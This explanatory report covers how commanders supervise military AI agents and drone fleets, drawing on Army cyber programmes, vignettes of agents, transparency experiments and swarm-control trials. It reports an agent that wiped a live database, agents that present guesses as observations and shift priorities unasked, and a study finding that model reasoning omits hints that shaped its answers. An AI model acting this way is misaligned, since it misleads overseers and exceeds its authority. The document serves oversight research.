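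Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes an unnamed defence intelligence security official at the Pentagon who welcomes the chance for people to build their own agents. The official also said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official does not work on the Agent Network and was giving a view of what happens when many offices adopt agents at once.

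At Fort Campbell, a Pentagon team built an agent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The team's leader says it cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that the team builds such tools on several platforms, including Maven, and relies on trained enthusiasts to spread them to other units. Each copy may then have different data, tools and users, which a central office could check only if it knew the copy existed.

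Defense One also gives two outside views on whether the agents can do the work. Vishal Sikka, a former executive at the software company SAP, argues that a language model can perform only a limited amount of computation per token, so it will make things up on tasks that need more. This is a good reason not to have a model calculate a flight path itself, but an agent can use an ordinary program for that. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worries more about a confident agent running without a log or a human responsible for the decision, and cites a company whose agent wiped a live database.

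### Agents with a job on the Army's networks

Army Cyber Command gives each of its agents the kind of job a person would have. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, about ten people who build and train agents for roles such as data engineer or host analyst (a specialist who examines individual computers). DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported in August that the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" and other teams searching the Pentagon's network every day.

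Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, has explained the process at several conferences. In his account, quoted in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, an agent has a qualification record for its role and trains to the same standard as a human, then goes on a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, staff teach it the correct method and it retrains. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) adds that the agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and move to the Army's real network over time. People therefore set the role, mission and limits within which the agent searches.

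Eubank said in August that no agent could yet accept risk on its own. Riley Ceder of Military Times reported that by October the command had mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents, and a governance board was deciding which tasks an agent might perform unsupervised. Eubank said then that all work still had a human in the loop. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, he also said that every team of agents checks in daily with its human team, which checks the work and orders retraining where necessary.

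A daily check-in amounts to approving each action only if the agent stops and waits for it. In August Eubank had described humans as "in and on the loop", which is probably closer to the practice. The distinction matters because he says an agent can do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent may do three months of human work between daily check-ins. The human team can't repeat all of it, so they have to take samples or rely on a summary. The comparison may come from an unusually favourable task, but even at a tenth of that speed, the team would have more than a week's work to check every day.

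Eubank says that so far none of the agents has strayed, and that the command intends to reduce their guardrails step by step. The clean record is some reason to extend trust, but it comes from the period when the guardrails were tightest, and it would show only straying that somebody noticed.

The command's data platform now includes NimbusAI, software that searches for threats and turns raw network data into briefings. An officer quoted by the U.S. Army says that a soldier's attention moves from digging through data to "assessing an already-identified threat" and deciding how to intercept it. Human analysts see what the software has flagged, and would need a separate search to find an intruder it missed.

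Project Griffin would go further by letting agents take defensive actions themselves, such as changing firewall settings or patching weaknesses, when an attack moves too fast for human analysts. The Army's requirements include an automatic audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, as ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports. So far these controls are only requirements in a specification. An undo function could restore a firewall setting, but it couldn't reverse the effects of an outage that had already happened, such as a unit losing its supply system for an hour.

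Officials' statements about using agents for attack are hard to compare. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, told Axios in April that the command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports on a planned offensive agent that "must operate with minimal human oversight", though it is not known whether a working version exists. The two statements may be compatible, since minimal oversight is not the same as none, but neither specifies what a person would see or approve before the agent acted.

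### One operator and a mixed fleet

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is the programme most like the lieutenant's coastal watch. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened a competition for it jointly with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million in awards. DIU wants software that can translate a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles from different makers (DIU, 2026). The companies go through increasingly difficult rounds, and any that fails one is eliminated.

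Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the warfare group, wanted commanders to state in plain language the effects, constraints, timing and priorities they want, without having to click through menus or program behaviours. The orchestrator would then work out which vehicles do what. The lieutenant wrote her order in roughly this way. Donovan's four headings would have prompted her to say more about fast boats and less about how to patrol, but they would not have helped her notice that "radio silence" had two readings.

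Donovan also required that the human, whom he calls the ethical decision maker, have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". If an aircraft leaves its sector, the operator should know not only where it is but also whether it is following a boat, saving fuel or avoiding a restricted zone, and which part of her order led to that choice. In the same statement, Donovan asked for greater speed and tempo to overwhelm adversaries, but the operator has less time to understand each change of plan when the fleet makes changes faster.

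On 19 November, the Pentagon gave an update on its competition for software that lets one operator command a mixed drone fleet. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the evaluation focused on technologies that let operators task, manage and understand vehicles across different platforms. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators used live testing and considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could work with a range of vehicles. The department will publish results when the competition ends. The announcement supports the claim that companies have tested such software with operators, but it does not show how many vehicles one person directed, how often the software misread an order, or whether operators could explain what their fleets were doing.

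The Pentagon does not appear to be waiting for those results before it buys orchestration software. NODA AI (2026) announced in August that it had won a separate $100 million contract to expand its own product across the armed forces. The press release does not mention the competition. According to the company, the software interprets commander's intent, has information on what each available vehicle or weapon can do, and keeps missions going when communications fail. Like the NATO cyber agent's design, this last feature gives the software more authority when contact is lost. The release includes no test data on how well the software follows a commander's intent in those conditions.

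Evaluators could check Donovan's condition directly by stopping a trial at random, asking the operator what a particular vehicle is doing and why, and comparing the answer with the software's logs. Measuring workload alone could reward software that leaves the operator less informed, because showing her less is one way to reduce her workload.

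## Why does the controller lose detailed understanding?

Donovan wants the operator of a mixed fleet to understand clearly what the software is doing and why. The lieutenant on the coastal watch could understand her orchestrator in several ways. She might know the mechanism well enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. She might know its current state, including where the vehicles are and the picture of the coast the software is using. Or she might know why it made one choice, such as sending the northern aircraft after a boat.

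A tired or overloaded controller may miss what is on her screen, but even a fully alert one loses some understanding because of how agents work. Richard and colleagues list seven properties of agents, and the table adds what a controller may not know as a result of each.

| Property | What it means | What the controller may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The agent keeps information between sessions and watches | Which past events affect its choices now |
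| Objective flexibility | It changes its priorities without instructions | Which goal it currently puts first |
| Expanding integration | It gains access to more platforms and tools after deployment | What it can reach today |
| Open-ended action space | It devises actions that nobody listed at the design stage | What it might do next |
| Proactive information seeking | It decides which sources to query | What it never looked at |
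| Accumulated non-determinism | Variation at each step feeds into the next | Whether it would do the same again |
| Multi-agent coordination and delegation | An orchestrator passes tasks to subagents, often in ordinary language | What instructions each subagent received |

Richard and colleagues link five of these properties to the difficulty of supervising agents, leaving out expanding integration and proactive information seeking. The second omission is odd, since they point out how much an agent's choice of sources shapes what commanders know. They inferred the difficulties from the properties and from documents on testing. They did no experiments, and their military scenarios are hypothetical illustrations rather than observed failures.

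### A trained model has no rules to read

Developers train a language model by adjusting a vast number of numerical values until its outputs score well. Nobody writes a rule that a boat doing 35 knots matters more than an unwatched stretch of coast, so nobody can find that rule by inspecting the software. Richard and colleagues point out that even the developers cannot interpret the model's internal workings. Developers mostly judge the model by how it responds to inputs they have selected, and can miss behaviour that appears only after deployment.

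The lieutenant is in the same position with much less data. She knows her orchestrator from training, a few exercises and what the testers told her. That may be enough on an ordinary night, but it gives her little idea of what the orchestrator will do in a situation neither she nor the testers have seen.

The controller can't check an agent's plan at a glance, because it may rest on forty queries and a chain of intermediate conclusions. Older military AI is opaque too. An image recogniser, for example, cannot explain why it labelled a shape as a truck, but a person can look at the picture and disagree.

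### The agent chooses what she sees

In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's common operating picture, the shared display of who is where. It draws on ships' radar, aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied reports. When it finds a gap, it queries the platforms it expects to fill it, so the picture is only as complete as the agent's assessment of where the gaps are. If the agent never identifies a bay as a gap, no aircraft searches it, and the officer sees the same empty bay on the display as if an aircraft had searched it and found nothing.

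The display could fairly easily show gaps in sensor coverage by shading each stretch of water according to how long ago a sensor last observed it. Unread written reports are harder to show, because a display has no obvious way to indicate the importance of a message that the agent never opened.

### Guesses that look like observations

In Richard and colleagues' vignette "Nothing to declare", the same naval agent keeps the picture up to date across changes of watch. It gives the incoming officer its own inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which.

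Suppose a radar contact fades near a headland at 03:00. The agent concludes that it was a fishing boat going into harbour, as two earlier contacts were. The officer who takes over at 04:00 sees a fishing boat in harbour on the tactical picture. At 05:00 the agent decides that the headland needs no aircraft because the only contact there was a fishing boat, so its own guess has ruled out a search that might have corrected it.

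Clearing the agent's memory at every change of watch would prevent this but also remove the continuity that made the agent useful. Labelling each entry as seen or inferred seems better, provided the agent keeps the labels when it summarises its notes. Human watch officers pass on guesses too, but the officer relieving them can ask whether anybody saw the boat go in.

Annett and Giordano describe a larger version of the problem. If the system that informed a decision also filters reports of the decision's effects, people may use its output to infer an outcome that no one has observed. For example, an agent might record a depot as destroyed because its plan predicted that, then base the next day's plan on the depot's loss. Like Richard and colleagues, they argue from how such systems work and offer no measured cases.

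### Adaptation or mistake?

Another vignette, "Initiative or insubordination", concerns an agent that coordinates strategic, operational and tactical headquarters. When the situation changes, it reorders priorities and passes new tasks down the levels without being asked. Suppose it moves reconnaissance aircraft from a port to a mountain road. It may have received a report that the enemy is leaving by the road, or it may have misread the commander's intent, but the aircraft do the same thing in both cases.

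Each level below then changes its own tasks to match, so a mistake soon looks like a coordinated plan. Richard and colleagues are concerned that the commander cannot tell which assumptions are behind the current priorities. In the goal-drift experiments, researchers could recognise drift because they had set the right goal and knew what pressure they had applied. The commander lacks that advantage unless the agent identifies the report that prompted the change. Even then, the agent could have misunderstood what the commander wanted done about a genuine report.

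### How small differences and rewordings add up

Two staffs could give the same planning agent the same problem and receive different options, even if neither made an error, because small early variations affect the rest of the trajectory. If a second run has a 98 per cent chance of repeating the first run's choice at each step, it will repeat all of a 50-step trajectory only about 36 per cent of the time. In practice the chance is unlikely to be the same at every step, and many of the differences would be harmless. Still, a controller who reruns the agent to find out why it made a recommendation may be studying a different trajectory.

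The controller also loses detail when agents delegate, because agents reword what they pass on and no engineer has fixed in advance what a message can contain. Richard and colleagues warn that an error can seem more credible each time an agent relays it. For instance, one subagent might report a "possible launcher", the next might drop "possible", and the orchestrator might describe the launcher as confirmed by two sources, although both subagents had read the same report.

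In the vignette "Three cooks, one broth", the planning agent's subagents each produce a sound plan, but the plans assume different force positions and timetables. Human staff officers would have had to talk to each other to combine their work, and some of those conversations would have exposed the conflict. Here the orchestrator combines the plans, and the controller may see only the finished one. The agents' messages are in a language people can read, but the controller is unlikely to have time to read hundreds of them.

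### Groups of vehicles

Behaviour rules make a swarm hard to predict, and the controller may struggle to explain its movements even as she watches them. Suppose six uncrewed boats patrol in a line. Each turns towards the largest unwatched gap nearby and keeps at least two kilometres from its neighbours. If one boat breaks down, the boats on either side turn towards the gap. This opens new gaps behind them, which the next boats turn to fill. The line may swing back and forth for some time even though every boat is obeying its rules. If the controller clicks on one boat, the display might correctly show "closing gap", but that wouldn't explain why the whole line is swinging.

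Shared memory can also make a group of agents change all at once. Richard and colleagues note that someone who watches the components separately may not see such a shift. Even researchers find group effects hard to measure. In one analysis that Richard and colleagues cite, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating software agents had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs.

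### Lost and rationed communications

When communications fail, the controller's knowledge quickly goes out of date. An aircraft that flies at 90 kilometres an hour and last reported 20 minutes ago could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last reported position. Her display may still show it as a single symbol at that position.

Less obviously, a force may ration transmissions to save bandwidth or avoid detection, so a designer has to decide what a short message should contain. Position, fuel and sightings will probably come first. The agent's reasons take more words and are easy to leave out, so the controller may know roughly where everything is without knowing why. If the agent sends a summary when contact returns, her account of the silent period comes from the agent whose conduct she needs to check. A full log on board would help investigators later, but not the controller during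 the chase at 02:10.

### Does the final human decision still count?

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that a controller's final approval can mean almost nothing under these conditions. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic focuses on language-model agents that combine intelligence from many sources or help manage a battle.

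She identifies four features that make these agents attractive. They show initiative, for example by directing another sensor at something unclear or deciding when to consult a person. They interpret messy and conflicting information. They break goals into subgoals and reorder them, and they use memory of past events to judge new ones. In one example, a commander asks which of several trucks might be carrying a hostage. The agent detects that three cameras picked up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing. With earlier systems, somebody would have had to program that goal in advance.

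Davidovic argues that the same features transfer authority from people to software. When an agent decides it has enough evidence to present something as a possible target, it has already made a morally and legally significant choice. She proposes a minimum standard: human judgement must be a key part of any ordinary explanation of why an outcome occurred. Usually, a force hits one target and not another because of how someone selected and combined the intelligence. She argues that if an agent did that work, human judgement at that stage fails the standard, even if a person signs off at the end.

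Davidovic compares the person who signs to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was near the crime and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith. To explain the wrongful charge, we would look first at what the officer left out. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for these tasks in lethal operations under current or foreseeable conditions, although she considers a ban unrealistic.

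Both parties in this story are human, which exposes a weakness in the argument. Anyone who approves a decision depends on the people or software that selected the evidence. A general with a large staff is in the prosecutor's position every day. Her staff choose which reports she sees, interpret her orders, divide up the work and remember last week's ambush. These are all good reasons to have a staff. The problem doesn't require a language model either, as Maven's detection of the vehicle in the al-Baghdadi raid showed.

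Software does remove human judgement from the selection itself. When staff officers filter the reports, a human decision still helps to explain the outcome, even if it isn't the general's. When an agent filters them, the only human decisions that help to explain the selection are those of the people who designed, tested and deployed the agent. Davidovic argues that these decisions are too remote, because the agent reinterprets their intentions as circumstances change. This is her best argument, especially for someone who wants human judgement for the sake of responsibility or human dignity. If the aim is safety, it matters more how often each kind of filter leaves out something vital, and Davidovic gives no error rates for either people or agents.

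The general can also question her staff. People rationalise and misremember, but she can check one officer's answer with another who read the same reports and may well see them differently. Subagents are often copies of one model, so a second subagent may repeat the first one's mistake.

How much authority the controller loses depends partly on the system's design. Davidovic worries that a language model will interpret even explicit instructions about when to consult a person. An engineer could instead write that check in ordinary code, for example by making the system stop for approval whenever a proposed target lies within 500 metres of a listed hospital. Davidovic herself recommends keeping some parts of the orchestrating software outside the model's control.

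Davidovic also says that there is too much data for people to oversee such agents in real time without other AI tools. This seems right if oversight means following everything the agent does. But an officer with an hour and access to the raw reports could still investigate one recommendation properly, and might find the missing alibi. At hundreds of targets a day, few recommendations would get that hour. The officer's final approval can be anything from a real review to a formality, depending on the time and evidence available. Davidovic's argument gives too little weight to that range.

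### What explanations can restore

The main remedy is to have the software show its reasoning, which researchers call transparency. Many experiments use a display with several levels. The lowest shows the software's goals or basic plan, the next adds the reasons for its advice, and the highest adds the predicted results and sometimes the uncertainty.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's advice was wrong because of outside information such as intelligence or the commander's intent. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more,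 without a higher workload or slower responses.

Later work partly supports this. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 transparency experiments. In one with several uncrewed vehicles, participants who had more information accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. A similar study replicated the improvement. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) also used a base-defence task with a team of vehicles.

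A larger experiment found a benefit only when the advice was correct. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 university students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The software's recommendation was right 75 per cent of the time, and students had 25 seconds to accept it or pick the other vehicle. In half the missions they saw only how the software weighed speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, graphs also showed which environmental factors, such as rain, the software had used and how each one changed a vehicle's scores.

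With the detailed display, students who received no other help accepted correct advice 91 per cent of the time, up from 85. Their rate of rejecting wrong advice barely changed, from 72 to 73 per cent. The graphs showed that a relevant factor was missing or had the wrong value, but students still missed more than a quarter of these errors. They were also more inclined to agree with the software when they used the detailed display.

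About half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. This made no overall difference, but they rejected only 64 per cent of its wrong advice when it was highly confident, compared with 74 per cent when it was somewhat confident. Overall accuracy with the plainer display works out at about 82 or 83 per cent, about the same as the students had managed without advice in 20 practice missions. The comparison is rough because the practice came first.

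Other results vary with the situation. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In another, by Gegoff and others, transparency improved rejection when people had been warned that the software was less reliable, but not when they believed it was highly reliable. That may be because people examine an explanation closely only when they expect a mistake. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study with a simulated drone swarm in which trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections, while trust based on reliability led people to rely on the swarm more.

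In a review of earlier experiments, written for Australia's DST Group, Bhaskara (2017) found that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best result and that too much information might overwhelm operators.

Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues used students or other laypeople rather than experts. The review also includes experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. These operators responded to faults faster when they were shown what individual pieces of automation were doing. But when an agent ran a plant-wide start-up, separate displays of its activities did not clearly improve the operators' awareness or task completion. The plant-wide agent is closer to what the lieutenant supervises, so the vehicle experiments may overstate how much explanation would help her.

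### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Tatasciore and colleagues' graphs showed the calculation the software had actually used, including its mistakes. A language model's explanation, by contrast, is more text from the same model, and it may leave out something that affected the model's choice.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about a quarter of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent. These rates may not apply to current agents, because the models are now old and the questions had little in common with military planning. But the results do show that a model can give a plausible explanation that omits what changed its answer.

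A misleading account can also affect whoever checks the agent. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised the false-positive rate of AI judges by up to 90 per cent. The judges were models, so human reviewers might do better or worse. An enemy who could influence what an agent writes might exploit the same weakness.

A log of the agent's queries and tool calls is safer evidence than the agent's own explanation, if ordinary software records the log. It can show that the agent never opened the latest report on a depot, but not how much weight the agent gave to the reports it did open. To test that, the system could remove a report and run the agent again several times. If the agent keeps recommending the same target, that report was probably not decisive. Davidovic recommends running checks of this general type, called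 counterfactual processing, while the agent is operating. They would use computing time, which is usually easier to find than an officer's attention.

### Which understanding does a controller need?

A controller rarely needs an engineer's understanding of the mechanism. Pilots fly safely without reading their autopilot's code, but they need to know when the autopilot will disconnect and which conditions it handles badly. According to Richard and colleagues, the controller of an agent needs a usable mental model of the current state, the likely next actions and the limits of performance. An engineer who could explain how the agent's language model processes words might still not know any of these.

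What she needs beyond that depends on her task. To veto an action under way, she mainly needs to know the current state, including how old each piece of information is and whether the agent observed or inferred it. Reasons can also help. In another of the nuclear experiments, operators had better awareness when the system reported both what had failed and why than when it reported only what had failed.

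A controller needs reasons she can check before she approves a recommendation. The officer who approved the strikes on the bridges and the depot needed the date of the depot report, the assumptions the subagents had made and any option that spared the bridges, not an account of how a language model works. A fluent paragraph in favour of the second plan could leave out the date, the assumptions and the alternatives.

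The lieutenant can't get either kind of information while her fleet keeps radio silence. She has to rely on what she knew before it left harbour, and above all on how well she could predict what the software would do when a fast boat headed for the oil terminal.

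## How well can one person supervise many agents?

If the lieutenant's six vehicles could report all night, she would know much more, but only about the ones she had time to check. Several could easily need her in the same minute. Researchers have tried to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle, using a simple formula, laboratory games and field exercises with more than a hundred vehicles.

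### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of similar robots that one person can control effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it together with neglect time, a measure of how long a robot can work without attention. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, give the formula as

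FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is the average time before an unattended robot's expected performance falls below a set threshold. Interaction time (IT) includes the time the operator takes to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and enter the command.

Suppose each vehicle can run alone for 90 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds. After the lieutenant finishes with one vehicle, she has time to deal with six others before it needs her again. The fan-out is 90/15 + 1 = 7, so she can manage her six.

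A vehicle may also have to wait because she is busy with another, has not noticed its warning or is still deciding which to help first. A later version of the formula adds this wait time (WT) to each interaction:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the result is 90/30 + 1 = 4, and she has two vehicles too many.

At the higher figure of seven vehicles, the operator has no slack. Seven interactions of 15 seconds take 105 seconds, exactly the time between the start of one interaction with a given vehicle and the start of the next with that vehicle. Any interaction that runs long makes another vehicle wait. With four vehicles and some waiting, she spends 60 seconds of every 120 on interactions and has the other 60 to monitor the overall situation.

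The formula also does not account for the quality of an interaction. If she halves the time she spends on each vehicle, the fan-out rises from 7 to 13, whether she has become quicker or merely stopped checking. Crandall and Cummings warn that a shorter interaction is not always more efficient. The effect could be large with software agents that run for a whole shift. If an agent works for eight hours between checks and each check takes 20 minutes, the formula gives a limit of 25 agents per person. If the person only skims for five minutes, the limit rises to 97.

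### A test with simulated robots

Crandall and Cummings tested the formula on twelve people, ten of them students, who sent simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. At each object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something on video. The maze "blew up" after eight minutes and destroyed any robot still inside. Participants played with teams of two, four, six and eight robots but could control only one robot at a time. Their score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

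The number of objects rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. But participants lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with two or four, so the best team size was between four and six. As teams grew, participants also became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried gave this range consistently. One of them, from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, estimates the limit from the time robots are active, but counts a robot as active even when it is doing nothing useful. The basic formula failed because neglect time depended on the person as well as the robot. With two robots, participants kept rerouting any that seemed to behave oddly, so no robot went unattended for long. With eight, they left the robots alone and thought more about overall strategy. A designer who took measurements from a two-robot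 team would therefore set the limit too low. Adding wait time made the predictions more consistent, but they were still too low.

The figure of four to six comes from this game and shouldn't be read as a general human limit. The simulated robots always knew exactly where they were, and the screen flagged every robot that needed an order. Crandall and Cummings say the results do not generalise to real robots.

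### Commanding the group instead of its members

Crandall and Cummings assumed identical robots doing independent tasks, but vehicles in a swarm affect one another, and a single order can cover all of them. Telling a group of boats to spread out along the coast takes no longer with twenty boats than with six. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey, describes control methods of this kind in which neither the number of instructions nor the workload changed significantly with swarm size.

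The formula could still work if it counted groups instead of vehicles, provided the lieutenant can treat each group as a single unit. Seven groups of twenty would then give her 140 boats. But if one boat develops a fault, she has to find it, separate it from the group and get another boat to cover its stretch. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that operators often still need access to individual robots for such diagnosis. They also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, because the limit depends so much on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

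Their own experiment tested the effect of changing the swarm's size. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones crossing a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. Small changes in swarm size between clips made little difference to accuracy, but participants tended to report more work when the swarm had just shrunk slightly than when it had stayed the same size. Accuracy fell after the swarm grew by eight drones and rose after it shrank by eight.

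Several participants described relief when the number dropped, but some of the extra effort seemed to linger. A controller whose fleet has just shrunk by two aircraft may likewise feel relieved before her workload has fully eased. But the effects were modest and the task was narrow. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

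### When intervening too early makes matters worse

The idea of neglect time is that a robot does worse the longer a person ignores it. But a swarm may do better, up to a point, if the person waits before sending the next command, because its members are still adjusting to one another. Researchers call this neglect benevolence.

Suppose the six patrol boats that follow simple spacing rules need eight minutes to even out their line after one breaks down. At five minutes the line still looks uneven, so the controller orders the two southern boats to close up. Their neighbours adjust in response, which takes another eight minutes. The line is ready after thirteen minutes instead of eight, and it would never settle if she corrected it every five minutes.

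But she can't always just wait, because a line that is still ragged after five minutes could also mean that a boat's position sensor has failed, and then waiting leaves the coast less well covered. To tell the difference, she needs to know how long this formation normally takes to settle, and the display could show that figure beside the time since her last order. The participants who kept rerouting their two robots in the maze show how tempting it is to interfere when there is little else to do, although that experiment doesn't show that their extra commands did any harm.

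### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest field tests come from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that ran swarms of small aircraft and ground robots through mock towns on US Army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes emphatically that one person can, based on evidence from the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

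The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. The commander loaded a plan the team had written beforehand, started its phases one by one, and added orders such as surveying a particular building. Software then chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. The vehicles planned their own routes, and the aircraft flew home by themselves when they finished a task. Adams told The Engineer, in *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, that the commander selects a play and can make minor adjustments to it. This way of giving orders is much closer to the fighter pilot's preset plays than to the lieutenant's order in plain English.

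The researchers measured workload by recording the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds. It classed 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours. The commanders' own workload ratings were also low in the first few days of the exercise, averaging between 22 and 37 out of 100.

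The overload figure is not very solid. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average for visual workload, taken from a model of a different task. Visual workload is probably the most important component for someone who spends hours looking at a virtual town, and an average would hide its peaks. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values near the mean of the good ones. They had also trained the algorithm on another task, in which people supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft.

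Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. They used the interface for several hours every week, so their performance shows what very experienced operators can do rather than what a soldier could do after a month's course. They also had help from people who watched for safety problems, changed batteries and set up the software that passed on orders, and from the experimenter, who relayed radio messages.

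On the main days of data collection, the "hundred robots" under one commander were 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that looked and responded the same in the headset. The two commanders worked together on the shift with the most real vehicles, 140. The targets were printed markers chosen because the vehicles' cameras could read them easily, so the commanders seldom had to judge whether a vehicle had identified something correctly.

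*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, examines whether a single operator can command more than 150 vehicles. It reports that by the later exercises the team could consistently deploy large swarms from mission-level objectives. Together, the two projects are strong evidence that one person can, at least sometimes, direct more than a handful of vehicles. But Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue, and a commander could score well on all three without knowing why a particular aircraft had turned back.

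### Too little to do

According to *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), people perform worse when they have either too much or very little to do. Having very little to do makes them less alert. This can lead to the out-of-the-loop problem, where a person stops following events closely and is poorly prepared to take over when the software fails.

If nothing happens on the coastal watch between 19:00 and 02:10, the lieutenant's average workload is close to zero. Then an aircraft follows a fast boat towards the oil terminal, and before she can give a useful order she has to work out where the other vehicles are, how much fuel they have and what the software's current goal is. If she had been directing the aircraft herself all evening, she would already have known most of this, but she might also have been exhausted.

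*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the physical responses of volunteers who directed robots through a language model. The volunteers were under less pressure while the robots completed their subtasks unaided. When subtasks failed and the volunteers had to work with the model again, their heart rate and skin conductance rose. These increases indicate stress, which may or may not have made their decisions worse.

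More autonomy therefore leaves the controller with a job that is harder to do well than one would expect from its average workload. The software handles the routine cases that would have kept her in practice and passes her the ones it can't handle. Rehearsing sudden takeovers would help, and so would giving her a regular part in the work, such as approving each change of sector. But every such task reduces the number of vehicles she can supervise.

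### Accepting the machine's answer

An alert controller with enough time may still accept a wrong recommendation. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, defines automation bias as relying too much on an automated system, or delegating too much thinking to it, even in the face of contradictory evidence. The presence of contradictory evidence distinguishes automation bias from ignorance. The officer who approved strikes on a depot without knowing the age of the report lacked that evidence. If the report's date had been on her screen and she had approved the strikes anyway, automation bias would be a likely explanation.

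In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students with the more detailed display still accepted 27 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 9 per cent of the correct ones. Suppose an officer had the same error rates on 340 recommendations in a day, 17 of which were wrong. She would stop about 12 of the wrong ones and let 5 through. She would also reject about 29 correct ones, so fewer than a third of her 41 rejections would be justified. If she saw these results, she might reasonably decide to overrule the software less often, although each of the 5 she missed could be a strike on the wrong building.

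The figures could be worse in real operations. The students' software was wrong a quarter of the time, which gave them good reason to look for mistakes, while someone who meets one error in twenty recommendations may stop looking. But an officer has training the students lacked and much more reason to care about the answer.

Kahn argues that putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security and can make accidents more likely. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off by catapult, for example, pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can. They are still responsible for the aircraft and have instructions to monitor the launch closely. This is a good argument against requiring manual control everywhere, but a catapult launch is a short, repetitive manoeuvre with an obvious right answer, and the Navy can test the computer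 on it thousands of times. A planning agent's choice of depot has none of these advantages. Kahn argues from cases like this one and presents no new data on how often people over-rely on military software.

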